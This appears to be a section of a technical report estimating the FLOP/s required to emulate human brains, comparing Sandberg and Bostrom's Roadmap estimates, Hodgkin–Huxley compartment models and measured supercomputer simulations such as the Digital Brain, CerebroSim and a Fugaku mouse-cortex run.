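Both formulas count operations at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Sandberg and Bostrom's own estimate for a spiking network counts them at every time step. It uses 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 steps per second, and the printed result is 10^18 FLOP/s.

Those three numbers multiply to 10^19, not 10^18, as Carlsmith also noticed. This doesn't seem to be deliberate rounding, because the factors in the table's rows for levels 3 and 6 to 10 do multiply to the printed results. Either one operation per connection or 10^14 connections would give 10^18. The table's dates suggest that Sandberg and Bostrom intended 10^18. They estimated that a million dollars' worth of ordinary computers would provide 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023 and enough for a spiking network in 2042. At their rate of 6.4 years per order of magnitude, a thousandfold increase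 takes 19 years, and 10^19 would have taken until about 2048. Most people who cite the table use 10^18, but anyone who accepts its inputs should use 10^19.

Sandberg and Bostrom chose such short time steps because some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of their two neurons fired first, and timing differences of less than five milliseconds can matter. To be safe, they assumed that an emulation has to resolve time more finely than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. They also gave each synapse four variables, because its response depends on how recently and how often it has been active.

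A program can record the time of each spike to well within a millisecond and still update each synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of a thousand times a second. If a variable simply fades at a known rate, one calculation when the spike arrives gives the same answer as a thousand small steps. With 10 operations per spike and one spike per second, 10^15 synapses then need 10^16 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the table's factors imply.

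The shortcut fails when a synapse depends on a quantity that changes between spikes, such as the receiving cell's voltage or calcium level. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that realistic models often link synapses closely to such quantities. Whether the extra factor of a thousand is needed therefore depends on how real synapses learn, which neuroscientists haven't settled.

Hardware is another reason to consider the higher figure. To deliver a spike, a computer must fetch the synapse's strength from memory. If each strength takes one byte, delivering 10^15 spikes a second requires moving 10^15 bytes a second. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 can move about 10^12 bytes and perform 10^14 FLOP each second. At one operation per spike, ten V100s could do the arithmetic for one brain, but fetching the strengths would take a thousand. The event-driven count is low partly because it leaves out these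 memory fetches, which are the slowest part of the job. Updating all the synapses in order does unnecessary arithmetic, but it suits processors that work best on long, regular runs of data.

A figure of 10^15 doesn't always refer to a simulation of individual neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom give the same number for a coarser model, which represents the brain as 10^8 groups of neurons with 10^13 connections between them and updates each connection 100 times a second. The figure matches the simplest spike count only by coincidence.

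### The simplest spiking brain

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the range of neuron and synapse models that modellers now use. The simplest are the integrate-and-fire unit for neurons and a fixed strength for synapses.

Using the figures above, updating a human brain's 86 billion neurons every millisecond, at 5 operations each, takes 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Delivering between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 spikes a second, at one operation each, brings the total for a brain made only of these parts to between 4.4 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

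Such a model would have no long-term learning. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that an emulation without any synaptic change would be a severely confused mind with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. It might still hold a thought briefly, since working memory may depend on ongoing network activity. But it would soon stop behaving like the original person, because it would forget conversations that the original would remember. Fixed synapses might be acceptable in an emulation that only has to run for a few seconds, but not in one that has to continue a person's life.

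A simple form of learning takes relatively little computing power if the computer does the work only when spikes arrive. Five more operations per spike, the top of the range for Hebb's rule, would raise the upper figure from 2.4 × 10^15 to 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The lower figure would rise only from 4.4 × 10^14 to 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, because most of that estimate's computation goes into updating neurons. A rule that had to run at every synapse every millisecond would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

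### Totals for humanity

Multiplying by the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, and by the 10.3 billion at the UN's projected peak, gives these totals:

| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | 8.3 billion people | 10.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough for tasks | 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 8.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
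| Simplest parts, fixed synapses | 4.4 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^15 | 3.7 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Clock-driven formula, 0.1 ms steps | 6 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 as printed | 10^18 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 as multiplied | 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^29 |

The estimates of 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP/s thus describe nearly the same network of neurons and synapses. If spiking neurons are detailed enough for emulation, 10^25 to 10^26 seems the better estimate, because it includes simple learning and assumes the computer doesn't spend most of its time on synapses where nothing has happened. The case for 10^28 or more depends on synapses changing continuously between spikes.

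## Measured simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

The estimates so far come from counting operations on paper. Several groups have also run networks of spiking neurons about as large as a human brain, the first in 2005 and the latest in September 2026. Of the whole-brain runs with a published speed, the fastest was 65 times slower than real time, on a supercomputer with 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). That run used far more hardware than the operation counts would require, because moving data took much longer than the arithmetic.

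### Fifty days for one second

Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the 13-operation neuron model, finished his simulation on 27 October 2005. According to his statement, reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the network had 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, regular waves that also appear in recordings of living brains. Simulating one second of brain time took 50 days on 27 processors running at 3 GHz, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time.

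A 3 GHz processor goes through 3 × 10^9 clock cycles a second, so each simulated second took

> 27 processors × 3 × 10^9 cycles per second × 4.32 × 10^6 seconds = 3.5 × 10^17 cycles

This is about a third of the 10^18 operations that Sandberg and Bostrom list for a spiking network, and about a thirtieth of the 10^19 that multiplying their inputs gives. The comparison is loose because a processor of that period could do a few operations in one cycle, but could also wait hundreds of cycles for data from memory.

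Each synapse got about 350 cycles per simulated second. Recomputing every synapse every millisecond would have left about a third of a cycle for each update, so Izhikevich's program almost certainly did most of its synaptic work when spikes arrived. This supports the lower way of counting, by spikes rather than by time steps, but only for synapses that don't learn. According to a description quoted in *large brain simulations*, the run used the same anatomy as a smaller model but had no plasticity, so its synapses never changed strength.

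The cluster couldn't have stored the network, because 10^15 synapses at one byte each fill a million gigabytes, or 37,000 gigabytes for each of the 27 processors. So Izhikevich's program generated connections when it needed them and then discarded them. Sandberg and Bostrom call the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" for this reason. Some of the 350 cycles must have gone into regenerating connections, whereas an emulation would look up stored ones.

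### The Digital Brain

Later groups used supercomputers, which cut the slowdown from millions of times to hundreds. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists the main runs. IBM's Compass simulator ran 65 billion neurons with 16 trillion synapses 388 times slower than real time. A Japanese team used all 82,944 nodes (individual computers) of the K computer to simulate a human-sized cerebellum of 68 billion neurons 416 times slower than real time.

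A smaller network, a simulated cerebellum of a billion neurons (about the size of a cat's), ran slightly faster than real time in 2019 on a machine called Shoubu. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that researchers usually choose a model that fills their computer and accept the resulting speed. A slowdown of several hundred times is therefore partly due to the size of model that researchers choose.

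The run with a slowdown of 65 comes from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, describe a model called the Digital Brain, with 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 3,503 nodes with four GPUs each. Its speed depended on how often the neurons fired:

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Seconds of computing per second of brain time |
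|---|---|
| 7 | 65 |
| 15 | 78.8 |
| 30 | 118.8 |

All three firing rates are well above the 0.1 to 2 spikes a second that seem realistic for a whole brain. Lower rates probably wouldn't reduce the slowdown much, because the machine spends most of its time on work it does at every step whether or not neurons fire. A straight line through the first and last rows gives a slowdown of about 51 at one spike a second.

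The published synapse total probably includes each connection twice. Lu and colleagues gave neurons in the cortex and subcortex an average of 1,000 inputs each, and neurons in the cerebellum and brainstem 100. With their neuron counts, that makes 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published number. The model gives every connection two types of receptor (the molecules that detect the chemical signal), which would explain the doubling. Both figures are below the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for a human brain. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware.

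The machine's theoretical peak was 1.51 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If 65 such machines could work together without losing efficiency, they would run one Digital Brain in real time with a combined peak of 9.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The simplest estimate of the computation the same network needs, counting 5 operations per neuron every millisecond and one per arriving spike, is less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on the result from Fudan's Digital Brain. The team, from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and several Italian institutions, simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs. The model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and it ran about 15 times slower than real time. If the number of GPUs needed grows in proportion to the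 number of synapses, simulating 10^14 synapses in real time would take about 2 million GPUs. The Digital Brain's published figures scale to 1.9 million. The close agreement is partly luck, because the chips, networks and firing rates all differ, but it suggests that the Digital Brain isn't unusually slow.

The Jülich simulations have not yet reached the size of a human brain. The largest measured run simulated 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Golosio and colleagues expect their program to reach 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER, a much larger machine at Jülich. They extrapolated from smaller tests to estimate what would fit in its memory.

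They also say the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses, but Lu and colleagues describe a table that records the source, type and strength of every connection. The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory, or about 9 bytes per connection, so such a table could fit, though tightly.

### Sustained and peak performance

A computer's peak performance assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. Sustained performance is what a program achieves, and for brain simulations it is usually much lower.

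The clearest measurement comes from the largest run so far. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 24.44 PFLOP/s. Each node has a peak of about 120.6 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), so the share of peak was

> 24.44 × 10^15 / (18,432 × 120.6 × 10^12) = 1.1%

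For every operation the program performed, the hardware could in theory have performed about 90.

LineShine does much better on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers. It sustained 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). If the test used all 22,680 nodes, that is 80% of peak. Linpack solves a huge set of linear equations, and a processor can reuse each block of numbers many times after fetching it. Brain simulations allow little such reuse, and the neurons that a spike reaches are scattered across memory.

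Communication between nodes is also inefficient, because CerebroSim's messages average only 357 bytes and network links typically need messages of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. But most of the performance loss happens inside each node, since even on 144 nodes, with a correspondingly smaller model, the program sustained only 0.21 PFLOP/s, or 1.2% of peak.

Lu and colleagues don't give a sustained figure for the Digital Brain, but they too say that memory access and communication limit its speed. A rough count supports this. Each neuron has four synaptic currents and a random background current to update, which might take 50 operations per step. With one-millisecond steps, the whole network needs about 5 × 10^15 operations per simulated second. Spread over 65 seconds, that is about 0.05% of the machine's peak. If the program used 0.1-millisecond steps, which it also supports,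 the share would be 0.4%.

The CerebroSim run does not establish how much computing power real-time simulation needs, because Feng and colleagues report computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds but not how much brain time the run covered. At 24.44 PFLOP/s, it performed about 7 × 10^19 operations. Real time would take a sustained 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the run covered one second of brain activity, but only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s if it covered a minute.

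### Why none of these is an emulation

The Digital Brain began with a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. The scan showed how much grey matter was in each of 23,863 three-millimetre cubes of his brain, and roughly how many nerve fibres ran between the cubes. In the model, a cube of cortex holds about 830,000 neurons. The scan can't show which neurons connect to which, or even in which direction a bundle of fibres carries signals.

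Lu and colleagues therefore turned the fibre counts into probabilities and drew the connections at random. Only 0.72% of cube pairs have any fibres between them, so the 24 trillion connections are based on about 4 million measured numbers. Drawing again from the same probabilities would give a different network that fits the scan equally well.

They then adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model's activity matched Feng's functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. The average correlation was 0.93 while he rested. For a picture-rating task, they fed the model signals derived from his visual cortex, and the correlation over the whole brain was 0.53. The model's activity also predicted his ratings moderately well over 30 trials, with a correlation of 0.575.

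These are respectable results for a model of large-scale brain activity, but they provide little information about individual neurons. Lu and colleagues fitted a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then drew the larger network's settings from the same distributions. If networks of such different sizes can match the same scan, a good match can't show that any particular synapse is right.

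CerebroSim has the same limitation. Its connections follow MRI-based probabilities, and it draws its synaptic strengths and signal delays from normal distributions. Feng and colleagues compare firing patterns in a normal and an epileptic version of the model, but they acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not appear to match functional MRI.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) cites a much smaller spiking model of a fruit fly's brain, built from a map of its actual connections. The model has about 10^5 neurons and 5 × 10^7 synapses. Even CerebroSim's human-sized network has two million times as many synapses. Bossard and colleagues also consider large spiking models poorly suited to fitting to individual people, because each attempt takes so much computation.

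The Digital Brain and CerebroSim also leave out learning, keeping every synapse at a fixed strength. Feng and colleagues left it out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Lu and colleagues list learning among the Digital Brain's omissions, along with the time spikes take to travel between neurons.

CerebroSim uses a more advanced version of Izhikevich's method, which saves memory by regenerating synapses when they are needed instead of storing them. A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. When a neuron fires, the program makes a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other values, then uses it to recreate the neuron's targets and the strengths and delays of its connections. In a test on 144 nodes, covering 0.78% of the brain's regions, a more compact index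 reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regeneration reduced it to 21.8%.

Feng and colleagues don't say whether the full run regenerated connections instead of storing them. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, which works out to about 27 bytes per synapse. That is enough to store every connection, so the run may have stored them all.

The method works only when any random network will do. A 64-bit seed can specify about 2 × 10^19 different networks, but if each of 10^14 synapses can have one of 26 strengths, the number of possible sets of strengths has more than 10^14 digits. Almost no real brain would match a network that a seed can produce, and nobody would know how to find the seed for one that did. The method would also fail for a random network that learned, because the program would have to store each strength that changed.

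An emulation would therefore have to store each of a person's synapses individually. Looking up a synapse's strength takes less arithmetic than generating it, so this doesn't add to the computation, but it rules out the most effective known way to save memory.

### Machines for 8.3 billion people

The table multiplies the hardware in each run by its slowdown, then by the 2026 population. The K computer's row covers only the cerebellum.

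| Run | Hardware used | Slowdown | One brain in real time | 8.3 billion brains in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 27 processors | 4.3 million | 1.2 × 10^8 processors | 9.7 × 10^17 processors |
| K computer | 82,944 nodes | 416 | 3.5 × 10^7 nodes | 2.9 × 10^17 nodes |
| Digital Brain, 7 spikes a second | 14,012 GPUs | 65 | 9.1 × 10^5 GPUs | 7.6 × 10^15 GPUs |
| Digital Brain, 30 spikes a second | 14,012 GPUs | 118.8 | 1.7 × 10^6 GPUs | 1.4 × 10^16 GPUs |
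| CerebroSim | 18,432 nodes | not published | unknown | unknown |

At the lowest firing rate, the GPUs needed to run the Digital Brain for everyone would have a combined peak of 8.2 × 10^28 FLOP/s, or 1.0 × 10^29 for the UN's projected peak population of 10.3 billion. These totals are close to the one calculated from Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for a spiking network, but only by coincidence. Their total includes only arithmetic, whereas the Digital Brain's is mostly capacity that the program can't use.

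The real-time columns assume that 65 times as much hardware would make one brain run 65 times as fast, which nobody has shown. The Digital Brain takes about 65 milliseconds to compute each millisecond of brain time, and every GPU has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. Adding GPUs would reduce the arithmetic each one does, but to run in real time they would still have to exchange spikes a thousand times a second.

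In CerebroSim's tests, a model of half a brain kept 93% of the ideal speedup when the machine grew from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes. At 18,432 nodes this fell to 71%, because the computation finished before the communication running alongside it. A model of the whole brain kept 94% between 4,608 and 18,432 nodes, but that test covered only a fourfold increase in hardware.

Running many people at once is easier, since separate brains don't exchange spikes. With 8.3 billion copies of the Digital Brain's machine, about 1.2 × 10^14 GPUs in all, everyone could run at 1/65 of natural speed. Each simulated day would take about two months.

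At 4,608 nodes per brain, LineShine has room for four simulated brains of CerebroSim's size. Holding one for each living person would take about two billion LineShines, even if the simulations could run at any speed.

The paper estimates have to be converted from sustained to peak performance. At CerebroSim's 1.1% of peak, a total of 10^25 FLOP/s requires machines with a combined peak of about 9 × 10^26, and 10^26 requires about 9 × 10^27. That adds roughly two orders of magnitude before any change in the model of the brain. LineShine's peak is for 64-bit numbers. Makers of AI chips usually quote much higher peaks, for 16-bit or shorter numbers, and a brain simulation would probably use an even smaller share of those.

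The two orders of magnitude describe today's programs and processors. Better software has already made one whole program, CerebroSim, 59% to 262% faster by replacing standard communication routines with a different method of sending spikes. Chips designed for spiking networks, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, might waste less of their capacity, but nobody has yet run a network the size of a human brain on them.

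## Detailed electrical models of neurons

The human-sized networks run so far use point neurons, which have one voltage and no shape. Level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, electrophysiology, adds the ion channels that produce a spike and the branches that carry signals to the cell body. Sandberg and Bostrom put this level at 10^22 FLOP/s per brain, ten thousand times their printed figure for a spiking network, though their inputs can also be read as giving 10^21. Emulating everyone alive at this level would take roughly 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP/s.

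### The equations for a spike

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard model of a spike in 1952, based on recordings from the giant axon (output fibre) of a squid. They treated the membrane as an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, like a capacitor, and its ion channels act as resistors whose resistance changes with the voltage. The voltage V then follows

> C × dV/dt = I − g_Na × m³ × h × (V − E_Na) − g_K × n⁴ × (V − E_K) − g_L × (V − E_L)

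C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the input current from synapses or an electrode. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a steady leak current. Each g measures how easily its current would flow if all the channels for it were open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops.

The letters m, h and n are gating variables, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how far the channels have opened. A sodium channel behaves as if it had three gates of type m and one of type h, and ions pass only when all four are open, so the open share is m³ × h. Each gating variable has an equation of its own. For m it is

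> dm/dt = α(V) × (1 − m) − β(V) × m

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage.

A spike happens because the gates react at different speeds. When the voltage rises, the m gates open almost at once, and sodium flows in and pushes the voltage higher. About a millisecond later, the h gates have shut off the sodium and the n gates have let potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. The equations therefore produce the whole shape of the spike, whereas an integrate-and-fire neuron needs a separate rule for when to fire and reset.

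The Hodgkin–Huxley model requires a computer to solve four linked equations in very short time steps. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, calculating a single spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator in the 1950s.

### Operations per millisecond

In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of each of eleven neuron models. He assumed that a computer updates every model with the same simple time-stepping method as the integrate-and-fire neuron, using steps just short enough for reasonable accuracy.

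| Model | Length of step | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 5 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 7 |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 1 ms | 10 |
| Resonate-and-fire | 1 ms | 10 |
| Integrate-and-fire-or-burst | 1 ms | 9 to 13 |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 0.25 ms | 72 |
| Hindmarsh–Rose | 0.25 ms | 120 |
| Wilson | 0.25 ms | 180 |
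| Morris–Lecar | 0.1 ms | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 ms | 1,200 |

The models in the lower half of the table trace the shape of each spike, so they need shorter time steps. The Hodgkin–Huxley count assumes that a computer can calculate an exponential in ten operations. Izhikevich thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model suitable only for small numbers of neurons, or for cases where speed didn't matter.

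Izhikevich's model can produce the same firing patterns as the Hodgkin–Huxley model with about a ninetieth of the computation. But unlike the Hodgkin–Huxley parameters, its parameters don't correspond to anything in the cell. That could matter for emulation, because a good enough scan might reveal physical properties such as the density of a neuron's sodium channels.

The operation counts are less certain than they look. Since Izhikevich's paper, modellers have widely accepted that the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs a prohibitive amount of computation (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020). Zanichelli and colleagues report that later comparisons have reached varying conclusions, depending on the benchmark and on how researchers measured accuracy. They put Hodgkin–Huxley at a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Izhikevich's model can also need hundreds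 or thousands if the user wants high accuracy. The figure of 1,200 is probably right to within a factor of several, which is accurate enough for this report.

Solving one set of these equations per neuron takes only about 10^17 FLOP/s, as in Carlsmith's comparison. Any computing power above that goes to modeling the neurons' shape and their synapses.

### Cutting a neuron into compartments

One set of equations is enough only if the voltage is the same throughout the cell. In a real dendrite it isn't, because a change in voltage fades as it spreads. In a simple cable, a steady voltage V₀ at one point falls to

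> V(x) = V₀ × e^(−x/λ)

at distance x. The length constant λ is larger in thick branches and in those with less leaky membranes. Sandberg and Bostrom give typical values of 2 to 5 millimetres.

Modellers divide a neuron's branches into compartments short enough to treat the voltage in each as uniform. A common guideline is to make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth of the length constant. At a twentieth, the voltage changes by about 5% from one compartment to the next. If the length constant is 2 millimetres, the compartments would be 100 to 200 micrometres long, but heavily branched neurons need compartments of 10 micrometres or less because their forks are so close together.

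Each compartment gets its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, plus a term for the current flowing in from its neighbours:

> current into compartment k = g × (V_(k−1) − V_k) + g × (V_(k+1) − V_k)

Here g is the conductance of the cell's interior between two compartments. The extra term takes only a few operations, so a neuron with a thousand compartments needs about a thousand times as much computation as a single-compartment model.

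Dividing a neuron into compartments lets a model reproduce events that a point neuron model can't. A cluster of synapses active together on one branch can set off a local spike there, even if the same number scattered over the cell would have little effect. Spikes can also travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites.

### Rebuilding the estimate of 10^22

Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments. With 10^4 for each of 10^11 neurons, a brain has 10^15 compartments. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, which suggests 10^4 steps per second. The processing table in the *Roadmap* combines these numbers with a cost of 10^3 FLOP:

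> 10^15 compartments × 10^3 FLOP × 10^4 steps per second = 10^22 FLOP/s

But the table labels the cost as "per ms per compartment". A cost per millisecond already includes the ten steps in that millisecond. Read literally, the inputs give a tenth of the printed result:

> 10^15 compartments × 10^3 FLOP per ms × 10^3 ms per second = 10^21 FLOP/s

Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per millisecond rounds to 10^3, which supports the literal reading for the basic equations. The printed 10^22 would suit a compartment that needs about eight times as many operations per step. Such a compartment is plausible, because real neurons have many more kinds of ion channel than the two in the 1952 model, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow each compartment ten variables instead of four. Both figures are defensible as long as it is clear that they describe different compartments.

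An appendix to the *Roadmap* gives another estimate for the same 10^15 compartments, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 times too low. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of compartments by Izhikevich's 1,200 operations and treated the product as a rate per second. The 1,200 operations cover one millisecond, as their own table of neuron models shows, so the entry should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Someone who relied on the uncorrected number would conclude that a brain of fully branched neurons needs hardly more computation than a network of point neurons.

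The memory figure in the same entry has a much larger error. At 14 bytes per compartment, 10^15 compartments need 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. The printed figure is 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is 10^11 times as much, so Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have multiplied by the number of neurons twice. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the incorrect figure as the top of the *Roadmap's* range for storage.

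Neurons also influence each other slightly through electric fields in the fluid between them. A model of this effect would need a three-dimensional grid as well as compartments. A human brain of 1.4 litres holds 1.4 × 10^12 cubes of 10 micrometres, not the 1.4 × 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom give. The grid would have about a thousandth as many cubes as the model has compartments, so it would probably add little to the computing power needed.

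Updating neurons only when a spike arrives greatly reduces the estimates for spiking networks, but it doesn't help much here. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to this method because their variables keep changing between spikes.

### Two measured simulations

In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran what was then the largest network of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. It had 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses, with signal delays matching those in a 16-square-centimetre sheet of cortex. Most of the computation went into the synapses, which had three variables each. The machine had a nominal capacity of 11.5 TFLOP/s, and Djurfeldt told Sandberg and Bostrom that it took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

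Sandberg and Bostrom divide the capacity by the number of neurons and report 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron. This leaves out the slowdown. Running the network in real time would take

> 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5,942 = 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

or 3.1 billion FLOP/s per neuron. The same correction applies to an older run that they describe, in which a Cray computer simulated 16 large cerebellar neurons of 4,500 compartments each and 244,000 tiny ones. They give 0.3 million FLOP/s per neuron, but the Cray ran 4,500 times slower than real time, which raises the figure to 1.4 billion.

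In 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated a far more detailed network on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It covered the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The cell properties and wiring came from the Allen Institute's databases, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025).

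Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire, a technology news site, that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. He added that slowdowns in the thousands are common for models this detailed, even much smaller ones. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.31 PFLOP/s on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. If both figures describe the same run, real time would take

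> 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 = 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The table scales both networks up to a human brain, by its 86 billion neurons and by its 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

| | Blue Gene, 2006 | Fugaku, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments per neuron | 6 | hundreds |
| What the FLOP/s figure measures | nominal capacity | estimated performance |
| FLOP/s per neuron, in real time | 3.1 × 10^9 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
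| FLOP/s per synapse, in real time | 6.2 × 10^6 | 9.0 × 10^6 |
| Human brain, scaled by neurons | 2.7 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| Human brain, scaled by synapses | 6.2 × 10^20 to 6.2 × 10^21 | 9.0 × 10^20 to 9.0 × 10^21 |

The two runs differ by a factor of eight in computing power per neuron, but by no more than a factor of 1.5 per synapse. Scaling either run up to a human brain by synapse count gives roughly the *Roadmap*'s estimate of 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s.

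Much of the agreement between the two figures is luck, because the Blue Gene figure is the machine's theoretical capacity, while the Fugaku figure is an estimate of the computation the program performed. All of Fugaku reaches 442 PFLOP/s on the Linpack test, so the nodes in this run could have reached about 405 PFLOP/s, and the simulation used 1.8% of that. Measured by capacity, the Fugaku run needed about 80 times as much per synapse as the Blue Gene run. A gap that large is plausible between neurons with hundreds of compartments and neurons with six.

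If the Blue Gene program sustained 2% of its machine's capacity, simulating a human brain with six-compartment neurons would take between 5 × 10^18 and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s of actual arithmetic, well below the *Roadmap's* range.

The Fugaku result matches the *Roadmap* partly because its smaller number of compartments is offset by more computation per compartment. If each neuron had 300 compartments, for example, a human brain would have 2.6 × 10^13, about a fortieth of the number Sandberg and Bostrom assume. By Izhikevich's count, those compartments would need only 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but scaling the Fugaku run by number of neurons gives about 70 times as much. Extra ion channels, synapses and shorter time steps could explain some of this difference, but probably not all. A brain with the full 10^15 compartments would need nearly 10^23 FLOP/s if each took as much computation as those in the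 Fugaku run seem to have taken.

Scaling by neuron count probably overestimates the computing power needed, because it treats the cerebellum's many tiny cells as if they were cortical neurons. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons reduces the Fugaku figure from 2.2 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^20.

Neither network was an emulation. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the mouse model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and only crude sensory input. He thinks Fugaku could fit a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but stresses that being able to run a model doesn't make it accurate.

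### A brain with five compartments per neuron

The 2025 report on brain emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues, including Arkhipov, uses a much simpler neuron model. Its "moderately complex" scenario has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which a synapse's pool of resources runs down with activity and then recovers. This reproduces changes in synaptic strength that last up to a few seconds, but the scenario leaves out long-term learning.

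*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that simulating a human brain with detailed electrical models of neurons would need a large cluster, but no larger than xAI's Colossus data centre, which then had 100,000 H100 chips. A web summary of the report estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, but doesn't specify the neuron model.

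A rough count gives a similar number for the five-compartment brain:

> neurons: 86 billion × 5 compartments × 1.2 million FLOP/s = 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s
>
> synapses: 10^14 × 10 operations × 10^4 steps per second = 10^19 FLOP/s

The synapses need about twenty times as much computation as the neurons, and with 10^15 synapses they would need two hundred times as much. The choice of neuron model is therefore less important than it seems. Event-driven updates could still help if the program applied them to the synapses and updated the neurons at fixed time steps. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would save several orders of magnitude. By the count above, the saving is at most a factor of about 20 to 200, because the neurons would still need 5 × 10^17.

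In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the project, similarly estimates that an "uncomplicated" model neuron takes one to ten million operations per second, about as many as one to eight Hodgkin–Huxley compartments.

### How much the dendrites matter

Five compartments per neuron and ten thousand are both serious proposals, and the choice between them changes the estimate of computing power more than any disagreement about operation counts.

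Sandberg and Bostrom lean towards detailed models, citing evidence that a neuron's shape affects when it fires and that interactions within the dendrites let parts of one neuron behave like small networks. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) goes further, calling integrate-and-fire neurons "almost certainly too far simplified" even for a fly or a bee.

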